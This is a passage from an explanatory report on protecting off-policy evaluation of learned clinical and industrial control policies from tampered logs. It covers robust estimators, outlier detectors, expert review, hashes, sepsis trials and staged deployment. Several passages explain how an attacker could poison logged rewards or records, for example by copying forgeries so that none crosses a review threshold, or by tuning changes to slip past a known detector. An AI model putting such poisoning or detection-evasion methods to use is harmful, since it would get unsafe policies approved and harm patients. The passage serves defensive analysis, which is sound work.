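where τ is roughly the number of steps the process takes to forget where it started. More data removes the first term but not the second, so the error itself levels off at a multiple of √c. Unlike in the ordinary algorithm, the size of the false rewards makes no difference. Maity and Mitra also prove that, for any estimator, some process exists in which the error is at least of the order ρ√c/(1 − γ) with probability one half, where ρ is the largest standard deviation that the true rewards may have.

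An example shows where the square root comes from. If c is 1 per cent, a log in which 99 per cent of rewards are 0 and 1 per cent are 10ρ could be unaltered, because its standard deviation is just under ρ. The average reward would then be 0.1ρ. But it is equally possible that every true reward is 0 and an attacker changed 1 per cent of them to 10ρ. At a discount factor of 0.98, the two possible policy values differ by 5ρ, so any estimator is wrong by at least 2.5ρ in one case. Cutting the corrupted share by a factor of 100 reduces this error only tenfold. When rewards have a known upper limit, as in the treatment example, the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to the share.

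The guarantee cannot apply when more than 1/48 of the rewards, or about 2 per cent, are corrupted, although the model allows any share below one half. This is because the theorem behind the median step uses at least 12 blocks per expected false reward and needs at least four usable observations per block. The analyst must also supply the corrupted share, the forgetting time, and limits on the average and spread of the true rewards. The upper limit on the error grows when some state is rarely visited, though Maity and Mitra have not proved that this is unavoidable.

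Robust-TD is limited for off-policy evaluation because it estimates the value of the policy that produced the data, which in a hospital is current practice. That estimate could still be useful in a safety test, because an attacker can get a bad policy approved by lowering the estimated value of current practice. Estimating the value of a new policy would require importance weights or some other correction, which could enlarge the remaining error in the rewards. Robust-TD also assumes that the recorded states are true, but the 2022 attack by Lobo and colleagues changed only the states.

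A newer algorithm, presented in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), comes closer to the off-policy case because it learns from data produced by a separate behaviour policy. It estimates the average reward for each state-action pair with a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of extreme values. The error again levels off at a multiple of √c, with a matching lower bound. One version doesn't need limits on the average and spread of the rewards, but it must still be given the corrupted share.

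The algorithm estimates the value of the best possible policy. Adapting it to evaluate a given policy would mean replacing the best action with that policy's action in each update. The paper's theorems do not cover this change, though it looks small. They also rely on the coin-toss model, in which an attacker cannot use all the allowed alterations on the records of the 200 treated patients.

### What each proof covers

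| Work | What it values or learns | Corruption the proof allows | Must the analyst know how much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | a learned policy | any change to records the attacker picks | yes, unless coverage is full |
| Ye and colleagues | a learned policy | changes to rewards and next states, up to a total | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | a given new policy | none, only heavy-tailed rewards | no |
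| Behnamnia and colleagues | a given new policy or a learned one, single decisions | a changed reward distribution, for learned policies only | yes, to set λ by their rule |
| Maity and Mitra, 2025 | the policy that produced the data | false rewards in records picked by a coin toss | yes |
| Maity and Mitra, 2026 | the best possible policy | false rewards in records picked by a coin toss | yes |

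None of these proofs limits the error in a given new policy's estimated value when an attacker picks the records. Lobo and colleagues studied this problem in 2022. Even a perfect solution would leave the error of c times q/p. When q/p is 30, keeping that error below 0.03 requires being sure that fewer than one record in a thousand is false, and no estimator can establish that from the log alone.

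## Can altered records be found before the estimate is used?

Robust estimators need an upper limit on how many records are false, but an analyst who could find and remove the false records would not need that limit. The available checks catch clumsy changes much better than plausible ones, and people usually detect a well-made forgery only by comparing the log with other sources.

### Searching for outliers

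Lobo and colleagues tested whether two standard outlier detectors could find the records their attack had altered. Isolation Forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of random features and flags records that end up alone after only a few splits. Local Outlier Factor flags a record if its surroundings are much emptier than those of its nearest neighbours. The attack altered 5 per cent of the records, with a perturbation limit of half a σ.

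| Task and estimator under attack | Isolation Forest: altered records found | Isolation Forest: honest records flagged | Local Outlier Factor: altered records found | Local Outlier Factor: honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, weighted doubly robust | 100% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| Cancer, per-decision importance sampling | 100% | 31% | 0% | 5% |
| HIV, weighted doubly robust | 47% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
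| HIV, per-decision importance sampling | 17% | 17% | 32% | 7% |
| Gridworld, weighted doubly robust | 100% | 90% | 1% | 7% |
| Gridworld, per-decision importance sampling | 100% | 50% | 3% | 6% |

The cancer log had 15,000 records, of which 750 were false. In the first row, Isolation Forest flagged all 750, along with about 3,700 of the 14,250 honest records, so about one flagged record in six was false. Local Outlier Factor flagged only 15 of the 750, along with about 710 honest records, so about one flagged record in 48 was false. Picking records at random would have done better, at one in 20. The attack may have moved many records by the same amount in the same direction, which would make the altered records each other's neighbours and therefore hard for Local Outlier Factor to detect.

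Lobo and colleagues conclude that the altered records are hard to distinguish from the unaltered ones. This seems too pessimistic for Isolation Forest in the cancer task, where it flagged every altered record. A stricter setting might have caught most of them with fewer false alarms, but readers cannot check this because they report only one setting per detector.

However, the attacker did not try to evade these detectors. An attacker who knew which detector the analyst used could make smaller changes to the records most likely to stand out. Rarer tampering would also be harder to find. If the attacker had altered only 75 cancer records and the detection rates stayed the same, only about one in 53 flagged records would be an altered one.

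### Is it worth discarding every flagged record?

In the cancer task, discarding every record that Isolation Forest flagged would remove all the tampering and 30 per cent of the log. But an importance weight can only be computed from a complete trajectory. If the flags fell independently, only about one 30-step trajectory in 39,000 would remain complete, and the log has only 500 trajectories. The flags probably cluster, though, because an unusual tumour tends to stay unusual for months. Some trajectories would then remain complete, but they would come from the most typical patients.

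That selection can cause a larger error than the attack. Suppose the 26 per cent of honest patients whom the detector flags are the sickest, and half of them survive, compared with 90 per cent of the others. True survival is about 80 per cent, but survival in the remaining records is 90 per cent. The attack changed the doubly robust cancer estimate by less than 4 per cent.

In the HIV task, the attack damaged the doubly robust estimate far more, but Isolation Forest missed more than half of the altered records. Discarding the flagged records would reduce the corrupted share only from 5 to 3.2 per cent. Discarding them all therefore seems not to be worthwhile in either task, though Lobo and colleagues did not recompute the estimates to check. It would be less wasteful to calculate the estimate with and without the flagged records and investigate if the decision changes.

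Even if a detector found every altered record, removing those records would leave gaps in the data. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) corrupted data from simulated robots and then removed exactly the records they had corrupted. The learning algorithms they tested did not fully recover, especially with small datasets, and those that learn from whole sequences did not work with incomplete trajectories. These results concern learned policies, but an estimate that depends on whole trajectories has the same problem when trajectories are incomplete.

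### Showing the most influential records to an expert

Gottesman and colleagues check only the logged steps whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5 per cent. For each one, an expert judges whether a patient in the recorded state, given the recorded treatment, would be likely to end up in the recorded next state. When several consecutive steps are influential only because they lead to the same reward, the expert needs to see just one of them.

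If the expert rejects a step, the analyst can declare the estimate unreliable, remove the step and recalculate, or restrict the estimate to patients whose value doesn't depend on that step. No expert is needed when an influential step leads to a state in which no similar patient received the new policy's action, because the log then cannot support an estimate.

In the intensive-care data, the method flagged six steps. One contained the doubtful blood-pressure reading described earlier. In another, the patient's level of consciousness and blood pressure fell suddenly, but the log showed no treatment until the following step. The intensive-care doctor attributed the apparent delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, the method no longer flagged that step.

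The doctor found two probable errors by reviewing six steps, which is a very good use of an expert's time. But the doctor was working with the research team, and the researchers planted no false records, so the study doesn't show how many forgeries an expert would catch.

The doctor questioned these two steps because they appeared to show a patient in danger whom nobody was treating. An expert would probably not question a plausible false record, such as one of an invented patient who receives a common treatment and recovers as most patients do.

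An attacker can also keep each forged record's influence below the threshold. In the earlier log of 1,000 trajectories, one forgery raised the weighted importance sampling estimate from 0.30 to 0.65. Removing it would change the estimate by 54 per cent, so the expert would see it. Four copies would raise the estimate to 0.86, but removing any one of them would change it by only 4 per cent, because the other three would remain. The method would flag none of them, although the estimate would be almost three times what it should be.

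If the data contain several copies of an altered trajectory, removing one at a time may not reveal them, because the remaining copies still distort the estimate. Statisticians call this masking. Removing similar trajectories as a group would expose the copies, but the analyst would have to decide which trajectories count as similar.

### Comparing the log with a trusted sample

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, assume that the analyst has a set of verified trajectories. They train a classifier to tell these apart from the trajectories in the main log. For each logged trajectory τ, the classifier gives a probability d(τ) that it came from the trusted set, and the trajectory's weight is

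$$w(\tau)=\min\Big(2,\ \max\Big(0.001,\ \frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)}\Big)\Big)$$

A trajectory that is equally likely to belong to either class according to the classifier (d = 0.5) gets a weight of 1, while one with d = 0.1 gets 0.11. The learned policy then imitates the logged actions, with each trajectory counted by its weight.

Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robots, corrupting 20 to 100 per cent of the trajectories. They added noise to the states or actions, shuffled the next states, or reversed positive rewards. They report that the method kept over 80 per cent of its original performance with up to 60 per cent of the trajectories corrupted. They did not test corruption optimised to mislead the classifier.

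The proof gives an error limit that doesn't depend on the corrupted share c, but only if the cap on the weights is at least 1/(1 − c). A cap of 2 therefore covers shares up to 50 per cent. Some of the most striking results involve much larger shares. With noise in the actions of every trajectory, a simulated running robot still scored more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary imitation. This is hard to explain, because the main log had no clean trajectories left to favour and, according to the paper, the trusted trajectories were not used to train the policy.

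All of these results measure how a learned policy performs in a simulator, and they may not carry over to a value estimate. Imitation learning does not use rewards, so reversing them does not affect it, but it would ruin an off-policy estimate. The trusted set also consisted of expert trajectories, and weighting a hospital's log towards its best doctors would change which patients and treatments the estimate reflects. Unaltered trajectories that are rare in the trusted set would also get low weights, and the new policy's estimate may depend on them.

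A trusted sample can still reveal tampering that the log alone cannot. In the earlier example, clinicians treated 200 of 10,000 patients, and an attacker could make a useless treatment look perfect. A verified random sample of 200 patients would include about four treated ones. If none of them had recovered but the log showed that every treated patient had, the fraud would be obvious. But if the attacker had changed only 20 of the 200 outcomes to recoveries, four patients would be too few to reveal the fraud, which would still raise the new policy's estimated value by 0.06.

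### Repairing records

Liu and colleagues' method needs no trusted sample and uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. A diffusion model trained directly on a partly corrupted log soon learns to reproduce the corruption. The researchers therefore first add enough noise to every record to hide the difference between honest and corrupted ones, and train a model on the result. They use this model to estimate how much noise each original record contains, and treat a record as corrupted if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They then train a second model on the remaining records and use it to regenerate the corrupted ones from neighbouring steps.

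The researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the data, either at random or by choosing changes that lowered the output of a trained value function. With the second kind, repairing the data raised the average score of all five learning algorithms tested, by about 24 per cent overall. But one algorithm's score on a simulated hammering task fell from 117 to 93.

These scores also measure learned policies. Repair poses a particular risk for a value estimate because it replaces recorded outcomes with predictions. If a patient dies unexpectedly, the repair model may treat the death as noise and replace it with a predicted recovery. The estimate then depends partly on the model's predictions about the treatment.

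The theory assumes Gaussian noise, and a false record with smooth, believable values may not look noisy. The choice of threshold also matters, but Liu and colleagues compared thresholds by measuring how close the repaired data came to the original, which a hospital with an altered log would not have.

### Hashes, signatures and source systems

Other checks ask where a record came from instead of whether it looks normal. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one digit in the file gives a different string. Pandian and Kshetri (2026), in *dataRLsec*, add a hash check of the trusted set to density-ratio weighting. Before training, the program compares the file's hash with a stored one and should stop if they differ. (The written description has the program stop when the check succeeds, presumably by mistake.)

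They report no measurements for this step, and the check can be bypassed. If no stored hash exists, or if the check is off, the program computes a hash from the current file and stores it. Someone who had altered the file could run the program once with the check off, and the altered file would then pass every later check.

A stored hash can't reveal tampering by someone who can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is stronger because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But valid signatures on individual records don't show that the set is complete. If an analyst drops trajectory C from the three-trajectory example, the signatures on A and B remain valid.

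In an append-only log, each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so removing or changing an old entry leaves a visible break in the chain. Whoever runs the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside has to keep a copy of a recent hash.

Cleaning the data changes records for legitimate reasons, but the original signatures then no longer match. An auditor would have to rerun the extraction code on the signed originals and confirm that the output matches the cleaned dataset.

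All of these tools show that a record has not changed since somebody signed or hashed it, but not that it was true at that moment. If someone heats a thermometer in a chemical plant, the system will sign the false temperature. In the Florida drug trial, a signature on the invented participants' results would have shown only that nobody changed them later. If the charges against the Houston transplant surgeon are true, his signature on the false entries would have been genuine. An append-only log would help more with the late amendments alleged at Kaiser because it would preserve the original entry and the date of each addition, but it wouldn't show whether a diagnosis was correct.

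Comparing the log with a system that recorded the same event separately can reveal a record that was false from the start. An infusion pump's memory might have shown when the patient with the suspect time stamp received fluids, and a death register can contradict a false record of recovery. To escape detection, an attacker would have to alter both systems consistently. The comparison doesn't help if one system copied its data from the other.

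Checking every record this way is rarely practical, but an auditor can use importance weights to choose which records to check. Suppose again that 20 of the 200 treated patients have false outcomes. An auditor who checks 30 records chosen at random from all 10,000 has about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Choosing the 30 at random from the treated patients instead raises the chance to about 97 per cent.

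Robust estimators require an upper limit on the share of corrupted records, and such an audit can also supply one. If 3,000 records chosen at random from a very large log all match reliable sources, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one record in a thousand is false. In the treatment example, it would take less work to check all 200 patients logged as treated, and then search the pharmacy's records for treated patients logged as untreated.

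## What should hospitals and operators of control systems do before deploying a policy?

A hospital should test a learned treatment policy on patients under supervision before relying on it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned treatment policies from past records. Only three tested the policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone. The three trials concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery.

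### Sepsis: what the offline values claimed

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. If intravenous fluids can't keep the patient's blood pressure up, the patient is in septic shock and needs drugs called vasopressors to raise it. More than 40 per cent of patients in septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still dispute the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

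The best-known learned policy for this problem is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published in 2018. They trained it on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients and divided each stay into four-hour blocks (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the design). It sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 treatments for each state.

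Fewer patients died when their doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concludes from this that such dosing exceeds a clinician's lifetime experience "many-fold". This conclusion is far too strong, because patients whose doctors agreed with the AI Clinician may have been easier to treat.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a concern critics raised in 2019 that, because the usual treatments have consistently poor outcomes among the sickest patients, a learner may prefer a rare treatment whose high estimated value is mostly noise. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers replied to another critique. They defended importance sampling but conceded that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their confidence interval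 might be biased.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, declined to use OPE on their own sepsis policy. They argued that a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so OPE would give almost no weight to the trajectories of those who died despite treatment.

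Suppose, for example, that 700 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 95 per cent of them survive. The other 300 are critical, clinicians treat all of them, and 60 per cent survive. Overall survival is 84.5 per cent. Under a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients, all 300 get a weight of zero, so weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's survival rate at 95 per cent, the rate among the mildly ill.

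If clinicians had left 3 of the 300 patients untreated, each of the 3 would get a weight of 100. The policy's estimated survival would be 66.5 per cent if all 3 were recorded as deaths and 96.5 per cent if all 3 were recorded as survivors, a difference of 30 percentage points.

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor, AI Clinician II, did better than clinicians and the original AI Clinician under three estimators. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two of the three estimators shared a fitted value function, and the cap on a trajectory's importance ratio was ten billion, which would stop almost no forgeries. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) argues more generally that newer sepsis policies also rest on OPE, so nobody has a reliable benchmark for them.

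### Errors in processing the log

Findings from 2026 suggest that many of these logs were wrong before anyone could tamper with them. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), Shengpu Tang and colleagues found that most papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own, had shifted the data slightly in time. A policy could then use a later event to predict an earlier one. If the test data contain the same shift, the evaluation looks excellent. In simulations, policies with this flaw overtreated or undertreated patients in nearly half of all states.

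The recommended remedy is to take the patient's state from the block before the treatment, but Frost and colleagues found that this creates a different error. In intensive-care records of insulin infusions, staff typically raised the dose 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. If both events fall in the same block, the processed log pairs the new dose with the previous block's glucose, and the high reading appears to follow the insulin it prompted. The remedy reversed the order of more than 70 per cent of such pairs.

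They then trained policies on simulated diabetes patients, where they could measure the true result. When they cut the data into two-hour or four-hour blocks, a direct method called fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved. With the original timing, the same method was reasonably accurate. The simulated decisions came at random times, unrelated to the patient's condition, so the size of the error may differ in a real hospital. Still, 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed had resampled their data into regular intervals.

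### When a trial tested the same idea

The vasopressin rule described earlier is a rare case where an offline result can be compared with a trial of a similar idea. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's reward was 31 points higher than that of clinicians' decisions (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). At each hour, patients treated as the rule recommended had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81).

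The same paper contained warning signs. In the held-out patients from the hospitals where the team had developed the rule, the interval ran from −48 to 129. The benefit was not statistically significant when the team used two-hour blocks or weighted the parts of the reward equally. The team asked for randomised trials before bedside use. *ABC’S of AI* also advised caution because earlier trials of this class of drugs had shown a much smaller effect, a relative risk of death of 0.95, and even that was uncertain.

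The clinical review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* had already cited the result among emerging evidence for starting vasopressin earlier.

In October 2026, researchers reported a trial of 3,959 patients that randomised hospitals to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reached either a low dose (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) or a higher one (0.4). Death rates at 28 days were 31.8 and 33.0 per cent respectively, which the researchers did not count as a reduction (HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026)). These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.95.

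The trial did not test the learned rule, which also used the time since shock began, organ function and lactate. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial explains that doctors could also depart from the assigned strategy, and such departures would shrink any real difference. But the median doses at which doctors actually started vasopressin were 0.14 in one group and 0.34 in the other, close to the rule's 0.20 and clinicians' 0.37. The result should lower confidence in the offline estimate, but it does not show that the rule is useless.

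Another large trial, reported in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), tested a broader version of what sepsis policies try to optimise. It randomly assigned 1,000 patients to less fluid with early vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. If the average difference between two such strategies is close to zero, a learned policy has to gain its advantage by matching treatments to individual patients, and the log has the fewest comparable records for evaluating those matches.

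### Control systems have better ways to check

Engineers can test an insulin pump's controller much as they would test an industrial one. Frost and colleagues note that US regulators accept a diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal studies of such controllers before human trials. In their version of the simulator, the policy adjusts insulin at least every two hours and an episode lasts at most 48 hours, so engineers can spot a bad policy quickly. A simulator also gives some protection against altered logs if the engineers did not calibrate it on the same records.

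Google first used a learned system to recommend data-centre cooling settings, which human operators could accept or refuse. In 2018 it announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly, within safety limits, and that operators could take back control at any time. Google had seen the recommendations work on real equipment before it stopped requiring human approval, so deployment did not depend only on a value estimated from logged data.

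A cooling plant's operator can see temperature and power use within minutes and can usually undo a bad setting, but a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a patient survives and cannot treat the same patient again under the old policy. A controller can also wear out equipment slowly or cause an irreversible accident, which puts its operator in a position closer to the hospital's.

### Should OPE only screen candidates?

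Many researchers would use OPE only to choose which policies deserve a trial. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, for example, calls its learned prescribing policy "hypothesis-generating" and asks for prospective validation before routine use. The sepsis record supports this view. Frost and colleagues warn that an inflated estimate could justify a trial that should never start, so OPE needs protection from bad data even when it is used only for screening.

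The opposing argument is that waiting also harms patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues put annual US deaths from sepsis at more than 270,000, and point out that trials with three or four groups may miss many possible ways of using a drug. Suppose a policy cuts mortality from 33 to 32 per cent. The same proportional fall across all those deaths would save about 8,000 lives a year, but a simple trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. For many treatment decisions nobody will ever run such a trial, and doctors will keep relying on habit and on evidence much weaker than a careful offline analysis.

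But OPE can't reliably detect a one-point improvement either. In the vasopressin study, an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45 per cent could explain the whole benefit.

The case for acting on an offline value estimate is strongest when the policy stays close to current practice and mistakes are small and reversible. The estimate can then justify starting the policy under supervision and measuring the outcomes. For a policy that would give a risky drug to many patients who don't now receive it, OPE seems to support screening at most.

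### How many records would reverse the decision?

Someone reading an offline result needs to know how few false records could have produced it. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposes a way to check whether dropping a small part of a dataset would change a study's conclusion. For off-policy evaluation, the same idea gives a reversal count, the smallest number of records whose removal or alteration would change the decision.

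Let Â be the new policy's estimated advantage over current practice. For each record, estimate how much the advantage would fall if the analyst dropped it, and call that ψ. Sort these from largest to smallest and add them up until the total exceeds the advantage:

$$k^{*}=\min\Big\{k:\ \psi_{(1)}+\psi_{(2)}+\dots+\psi_{(k)}>\hat A\Big\}$$

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies this procedure to gene data and explains that the approximation works best when the number of records removed is a small fraction of the dataset. It may fail when that number is large, but then the result is not fragile in the relevant sense. The analyst should rerun the estimate without the chosen records. If the decision changes, the number removed is an upper bound on the smallest number of records whose removal would change it.

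Take a log with one decision for each of 100,000 patients. Clinicians gave a drug to a random 10,000 of them, and the new policy would give it to a random half. In the log, 80 per cent of untreated patients survive. If 82 per cent of treated patients survive, the new policy's value is 0.810 against 0.802 for current practice, an advantage of 0.8 percentage points. If 92 per cent survive, the advantage is 4.8 points. The new policy is better only if treated patients really do survive more often, so the count depends on how the log might be wrong:

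| Possible fault in the log | False or missing records needed, advantage of 0.8 points | False or missing records needed, advantage of 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who died appear as survivors | 201 | 1,201 |
| Somebody deleted treated patients who died | 251 | 1,501 |
| Somebody invented treated patients who survived | 1,001 | 6,001 |

The last row corresponds to dropping records, as the original method does. Dropping records makes the small advantage look five times as robust as it is against altered outcomes, so a fragility report should include all three numbers.

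If a hospital requires the 95 per cent lower bound on the advantage to be above zero, fewer false outcomes are enough to reverse its decision, and the counts in the first row fall to 132 and 1,132. Both advantages are statistically significant, but false outcomes in 0.13 per cent of the log could account for the approval of the policy with the smaller one. With ten times as many patients, the share needed to account for the estimate itself would still be about 0.2 per cent.

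The count becomes useful when the hospital compares it with an audit. If an auditor checks 1,000 random records and all are correct, the log could still plausibly contain about 300 false ones. That is more than 201, so altered outcomes might explain the small advantage, but on this scale they could not explain the large one. The audit of 3,000 records described earlier would lower the limit to about 100, too few to explain the small advantage either. Neither audit can find deleted patients, because it samples only records still in the log. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the log with a separate admissions list.

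In the sepsis example, where the three untreated critical patients were all recorded as survivors, the count is 2 out of 1,000. No hospital should act on the estimated policy value in that case, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

An attacker who alters thousands of records can create both a large advantage and a high count, so a high count does not prove that the data are untampered. This is another reason to report the count alongside an audit.

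### What law and official guidance ask for

The EU AI Act classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk. Once its duties for such systems apply, Article 15 will require them to be robust and secure, with measures where appropriate against manipulation of the training data. Records used only to evaluate a finished policy are arguably not training data, but Article 10 also covers testing data, which it requires to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer who reads only the passage on manipulation could protect the training data but neglect the records used to estimate the policy's value.

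In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to keep training and test data independent. In 2025, US and allied security agencies advised organisations to track where their AI data come from and protect the data with hashes and digital signatures. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither involves anything like a reversal count.

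### A sequence of checks

The checks below run from cheap to expensive, and a policy that fails one should not move on to the next.

| Check | Failure it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | tampering or errors in one source | a processing error that the analyst repeats in both |
| Several estimators | one extreme weight or one bad fit | false records that mislead all of them |
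| Fragility report and audit | a decision that depends on a few records | faults shared by the log and the audit's sources |
| Silent running | wrong time stamps, missing inputs, strange recommendations | a wrong estimate of the benefit |
| Staged release | a policy much worse than its estimate | small or slow harms |
| Monitoring | later changes in patients, equipment or data | harms that nobody records |
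| Ability to revert | a failure that would otherwise continue | harm already done |

Independent data should come from an organisation whose records could not have been altered by anyone who tampered with the original data. Kalimouttou and colleagues used three outside datasets covering 227 hospitals, which a single insider could hardly have corrupted. However, they prepared those records in the same hourly blocks as the original data, so a second team should ideally process the outside data from scratch.

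When a hospital uses several estimators, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. If weighted importance sampling and a direct method produce opposite results, the hospital should find out why before going further, rather than average them.

During silent running, the policy makes recommendations alongside current practice, but nobody acts on them. The hospital can save each recommendation as it appears, then recompute it weeks later from the extracted log. If the two differ, the extraction has changed the data, perhaps by using information that was not available at the time. This comparison would probably expose the time shift that Tang and colleagues found. Silent running can't show whether patients would do better under the policy, because they still receive the old treatment.

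A staged release supplies that evidence. The hospital could introduce the policy in a few randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths in the other wards. In the earlier example of the harmful drug, survival fell from 70 to 60 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall that large would require about 350 patients in each group, or more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. An industrial operator could begin by running the policy on one machine, with narrow limits on each setting and a person watching.

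Monitoring should use outcomes from a source that anyone who tampered with the logged data cannot edit, such as a death register or a separate power meter. Otherwise that person can keep making the policy look good after deployment.

The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the policy, and who can order that without asking the team that built it. Staff need to keep practising the old way of treating patients, and a plant needs to keep its old controller installed and working, so that they can switch back if the policy is stopped.
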